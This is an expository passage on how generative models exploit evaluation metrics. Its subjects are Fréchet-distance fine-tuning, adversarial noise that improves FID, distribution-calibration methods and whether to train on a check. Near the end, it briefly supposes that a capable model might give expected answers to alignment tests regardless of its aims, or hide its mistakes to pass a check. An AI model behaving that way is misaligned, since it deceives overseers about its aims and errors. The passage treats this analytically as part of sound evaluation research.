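Fine-tuning on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 alone worsened the FID but improved the average ratio more than fine-tuning on Inception did. In Yang and colleagues' examples, these models also produced objects with a more convincing structure than the model with the best FID did. The blind comparison did not pair these models with that one, so support for the claim that a worse FID can go with better-looking pictures comes from those examples and the other networks.

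A larger generator fine-tuned on three of the six networks achieved the best average ratio for 256×256-pixel images, 1.89. An asterisk in the next table marks a network that the model trained on.

| Network | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on Inception | After fine-tuning on three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.37 | 0.43* | 0.46* |
| MAE | 6.25 | 3.42 | 0.35* |
| SigLIP2 | 15.33 | 10.81 | 2.46* |
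| ConvNeXt | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | 5.43 | 3.58 | 1.74 |
| CLIP | 11.68 | 10.27 | 5.77 |
| Average | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 |

The figure of 1.89 averages the model's ratios on two groups of networks: 1.09 on the three used in its training and 2.69 on the other three. The 2.69 is the better guide to how far the pictures still are from real ones. It was 6.09 before fine-tuning, so much of the improvement carried over to networks not used in training.

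A better FID does not always carry over to other networks or to visible image quality. Yang and colleagues also deliberately over-optimised a generator on Inception-based scores, using a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The FID still improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the average ratio over six networks rose from 13.70 to 50.66, and the pictures had unnatural colours and obvious flaws.

### Noise that improves the FID

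Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this kind of failure Fréchet hacking. To demonstrate it, they left a generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower the FID when added to every picture. The pattern they found reduced the FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but left visible speckle. The whole gain therefore came from noise that improved the score computed from Inception's features while making the pictures look worse to people.

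The same thing can happen in ordinary fine-tuning. In a run that trained another small generator on Inception features, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000 while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%, so a developer who watched only the FID would have kept training.

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues add a network that changes during training. It learns to make the Fréchet distance between real and generated pictures as large as possible, while the generator learns to make it small, much as in a GAN. Errors that the fixed networks miss can then still raise the loss. But the added network could also raise the distance just by scaling up its features. Multiplying them all by 10 would multiply the distance by 100 without revealing any new difference. To prevent this, they rescale the features so that those of real pictures always have the same mean and covariance. When they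 left out the rescaling, the FID rose to 10.69.

They judged the result on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three networks that neither method trains on. For one medium-sized generator, the average ratio on these networks was 5.46 after fine-tuning with the fixed networks alone and 3.20 with the added one. The gain was smaller for the generator that had scored 1.89 on all six networks, from 2.69 to 2.50 on these three and from 1.89 to 1.74 on all six.

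Two other remedies ranked in opposite order on FID and on the unused networks. Adding an ordinary discriminator that judges small patches of a picture improved a small generator's FID from 1.00 to 0.90 but worsened the ratio on the unused networks from 8.45 to 8.90. A method called DMD, which adds guidance from a separately trained critic, worsened FID to 1.77 but improved the ratio to 6.75.

### Which differences make up the distance

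*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits the Fréchet distance into parts, because a single number cannot show what a generator gets wrong. The distance between two bell curves is the average squared shift needed to turn one into the other by the shortest route. Any shift in a space of 2,048 features is a sum of shifts along 2,048 perpendicular directions, so the directions' contributions add up to the total distance.

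They applied this to pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The FID was 14.6. One direction accounted for 24% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. To interpret the directions, they sorted photographs by descriptions such as "a single clean subject" and "a cluttered scene" with CLIP, a network that links pictures with text. The leading direction mostly matched simplicity of composition, and the generated pictures were shifted about 0.7 standard deviations towards simple scenes with one subject.

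This helps to explain why Stable Diffusion's pictures get better scores from ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences, but a worse FID when the model takes more steps to make each picture. Lee and Kim compared settings from 15 to 50 steps and found that two thirds of the rise in FID came from the composition direction. Both metrics could be right, since each picture may be more attractive while the set as a whole moves further from the mixture of cluttered and simple scenes in COCO. The rise in FID is a false alarm if the target is attractive pictures, but if the target is the COCO distribution, it reflects a systematic difference that no score for single pictures could show.

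The second direction mixes brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. The generated pictures had only 56% of the real variance along this direction, yet it made up less than 4% of the FID. This may partly explain why the FID did not improve with the brightness fixes for the same model. However, the directions match concepts only loosely, especially this one, so the names are only rough labels.

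The choice of network affects how much each kind of error counts. For videos, researchers apply the same formula to features from a network that recognises actions. In an experiment with deliberately damaged videos, the directions related to flicker made up less of this distance than those related to the appearance of single frames. With features from another video network, VideoMAE-v2, the flicker directions made up more. Training on the first distance would therefore reward a model less for removing flicker.

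Guessing the cause of a gap from its total size can mislead, as work on proteins shows. Earlier researchers had partly attributed a gap between generated and natural proteins to missing beta sheets, one of the common ways a protein chain folds. Lee and Kim found that a direction related to the regularity of the structure accounted for most of the gap, while the direction that separates beta sheets from helices accounted for little. Training a model to produce more beta sheets might therefore have barely changed the gap.

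### Correcting chosen averages

If developers know which statistic is wrong, they can correct it directly and try to leave everything else unchanged. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, state this as an optimisation problem. Let *h*(*x*) be a number computed from an output *x*, such as 1 if a picture shows a lion and 0 otherwise, and let *h*\* be the desired average. They look for the model with the smallest KL divergence from the original model among all those whose average of *h*(*x*) is *h*\*.

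If the model could represent any distribution, the solution would be

new probability of *x* ∝ old probability of *x* × exp(*α* *h*(*x*)),

where the number *α* is whatever makes the average come out right. With several statistics, the exponent is a sum with one *α* for each. Mathematicians call this an exponential tilt. It has the same form as the ideal solution in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with *α* *h*(*x*) as the reward.

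Suppose a model produces two kinds of output equally often and should produce the first kind 80% of the time. The odds of the first kind have to rise from 1 to 4, so *α* = ln 4, or about 1.39, and the KL divergence from the original is about 0.19 nats per output. The ideal correction changes only the proportions of the two kinds, so every output keeps its old relative frequency within its kind.

A real network can only approximate this. Smith and colleagues propose two losses. The relax loss is

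(average of *h*(*x*) − *h*\*)² + *λ* × KL divergence from the original model,

where a smaller *λ* brings the average closer to its goal but lets the model change more. They subtract an estimate of the batch average's variance to remove the bias it causes. The reward loss instead estimates *α* from a large sample of the original model's outputs, then uses *α* *h*(*x*) as a reward for fine-tuning.

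They tested both losses on proteins, pictures and stories. The relax loss usually corrected the averages better.

Two models, Genie 2 and ESM3, designed proteins with too few beta strands, the segments that make up beta sheets. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them toward 99 targets taken from natural proteins. Each target was the share of proteins whose proportions of helices and strands did not exceed set limits. Fine-tuning reduced the distance from the natural distribution almost fivefold for Genie 2 and about twofold for ESM3, but slightly more designs failed a test of physical plausibility. For Genie 2, 14% failed after fine-tuning, compared with 74% when the researchers tried to increase variety by adding noise during generation.

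Researchers fine-tuned an image model to generate six wild animals in equal shares. Before fine-tuning, it drew lions 36% of the time and foxes and wolves less than 7% combined. Fine-tuning cut the total variation distance from equal shares from 0.306 to 0.101, but the FID worsened from 15.9 to 21.0, even though the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with real photographs balanced by species. About 8% of the pictures now showed animals outside the wild group, and some blended two species. Species counts alone would have shown a clear success, but the FID, which was not used in the fine-tuning, revealed the new errors.

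Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, wrote children's stories about people in various jobs. Only 18% of its stories about a lawyer made the lawyer a woman, although women made up 41% of American lawyers in 2024. Smith and colleagues set equal numbers of men and women as the goal, which was their choice about what the stories should be like rather than a measured rate. Training with the relax loss left less than a third as much imbalance as an earlier method did. The log-probability of a token changed by less than 0.01 nats on average, so the log-loss barely changed even though the gender balance improved substantially.

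The researchers also checked six jobs they had left out of the fine-tuning. The balance improved for four and worsened for two, so training on stories about some jobs did not reliably balance the model's stories about others.

In simulations with bell curves, the reward loss stopped working beyond about 30 goals. No reweighting of the sampled outputs could meet all the goals at once, so no suitable values of *α* existed. The researchers also had to reduce the goals for the protein models from 99 to 15 to use the reward loss. In the simulations, the relax loss removed most of the error with up to 1,000 goals, but it changed the model more than the ideal solution would, and the excess grew with the number of goals.

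Both losses work less well for rare outputs. When the goal was to halve the rate of an output that occurred 1% of the time, fine-tuning removed 80% to 90% of the error. At a rate of 0.1%, it removed about half of the error, because a batch of 100 outputs usually contained no example. A word like "goblin" could easily be that rare. The method also requires the probability of each output, so it does not work for GANs.

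### From averages to whole distributions

Here too, a model can match the averages and still get the distribution wrong. For example, every generated protein could have the average share of beta strands, while natural proteins range from none to many. The 99 goals for the protein models were a way to avoid this problem, but the number of goals needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

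*Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning* (Diamant and Trippe, 2026) replaces the squared error in the averages with the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance used in two-sample tests, and keeps the KL penalty. With the simplest kernel, the new loss equals the relax loss. If the kernel can detect any difference between distributions, the loss reaches zero only when the generated and target features have the same distribution. On the protein task, the remaining distance from natural proteins was about half as large as with the 99 goals.

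In a test with antibiotics, only 174 molecules were available as examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on their log-loss made the outputs more like antibiotics, but many of the new molecules were chemically impossible. Diamant and Trippe instead trained the model to match the distribution of Morgan fingerprints, lists that record which small groups of atoms a molecule contains. Their model came closer to the antibiotics and produced fewer impossible molecules than the original model did. One reason is that the software gave impossible molecules a default fingerprint unlike those of real antibiotics, so producing them raised the loss.

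They then measured the overall shape of each molecule's framework and eleven general chemical properties, none of which the model had trained on. The distributions of both had moved closer to those of the antibiotics. More than 98% of the molecules were different from one another, so the model had not just learned to repeat a few.

In a third test, a model generated DNA sequences intended to activate genes in particular kinds of cell. Fine-tuning made the predicted activity more realistic for most of the 47 conditions. The researchers compared the outputs with real sequences held out of training, but they used the same network, AlphaGenome, to predict activity in both training and testing. The test therefore could not detect sequences whose activity AlphaGenome predicted wrongly. Laboratory measurements or predictions from a different network would be stronger evidence.

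The kernel distance becomes less able to detect differences as the number of features grows, and someone still has to choose those features. The method also requires the probability of each step that produced an output, which some newer image generators do not provide.

### When to train on a check

These experiments support both sides of the argument over whether developers should train on a check or keep it for testing. Training on a check can remove a real fault, as it did for the protein models. But passing the check then becomes weaker evidence about other aspects of output quality, because a model can learn to pass in ways that have little to do with how good its outputs are.

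Bayes' rule shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each training run produces either a good model or a bad one, and developers keep only a model that passes. Then

odds that a passing model is good = odds that a run produces a good model × (share of good models that pass / share of bad models that pass).

Training on the check may raise the first factor and lower the second. The figures in this table are invented, but they show that the outcome can go either way:

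| | Check kept for testing | Trained on the check, large benefit | Trained on the check, small benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that produce a good model | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Good models that pass | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Bad models that pass | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Runs that pass | 42% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Passing models that are good | 43% | 51% | 31% |

In the middle column, training on the check has made it almost useless as a test, but developers are still better off because the training also made good models much more common. In the last column, the increase in good models is too small to make up for the lost information. A blanket rule for or against training on checks is therefore wrong.

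The best choice also depends on how many runs developers can do. Those who keep the check for testing need about 2.4 runs, on average, to get one that passes. If they can do only one run and must use the resulting model, the quality of the test hardly matters, and they should do whatever makes a good model most likely.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that developers know the percentages, but usually neither is true. Successive runs share data, methods and staff, so a series of failures suggests that the whole approach seldom produces good models, and a pass after many failures is weaker evidence of a good model than the formula implies. A check can also favor bad models. If it rewards a model for admitting few mistakes, a model that hides its mistakes may pass more often than an honest one.

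The effect of training a model on a metric can depend on when in training it happens. Some safety researchers want to test whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its makers intend, and a simple test is to ask it. Early in training, a model may be too weak to give a convincing false answer, so rewarding the right answers might influence its aims. A more capable model could learn to give the expected answers whatever its aims are, in which case the same reward would only teach it to pass the test. Measuring how often either happens is hard because it would require another way to tell which models are aligned.

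Developers can sometimes use a check to find the cause of a flaw, then fix the cause without training on the check. The researchers who corrected Stable Diffusion's brightness changed the noise and the starting input rather than training on a brightness histogram, so the histogram remained a fair test. With a large enough budget, developers can also use a check on trial runs to find which training methods fail, then train the final model with the best method and keep the check for testing.

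### What a held-out metric adds

A held-out metric is one that was not used to train or select the model. If it improves along with the training metric, the outputs have probably become better in a way that both can measure. If it gets worse, as the CLIP ratio did between steps 50,000 and 75,000, developers know that further training is doing some harm, even if they have not yet identified it.

Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence when the metrics differ more. The three networks that Gao and colleagues held out were trained on different data and by different methods from Inception, but all three ratios still use the Fréchet formula, so they compare only means and covariances. Human judges, a count of species and a test of chemical validity have less in common with the training loss. Yang and colleagues ran their blind comparison because a model might exploit an average over six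 networks just as it exploits one.

A metric also stops being held out once developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they compare 20 equally good versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be almost 1.9 points above the true value. Scoring the chosen version again on fresh outputs removes this advantage if it came from the particular outputs sampled. But if the versions differ in how well they happen to exploit the metric, the advantage will persist on fresh outputs, and developers can detect it only with a metric they have not yet used.
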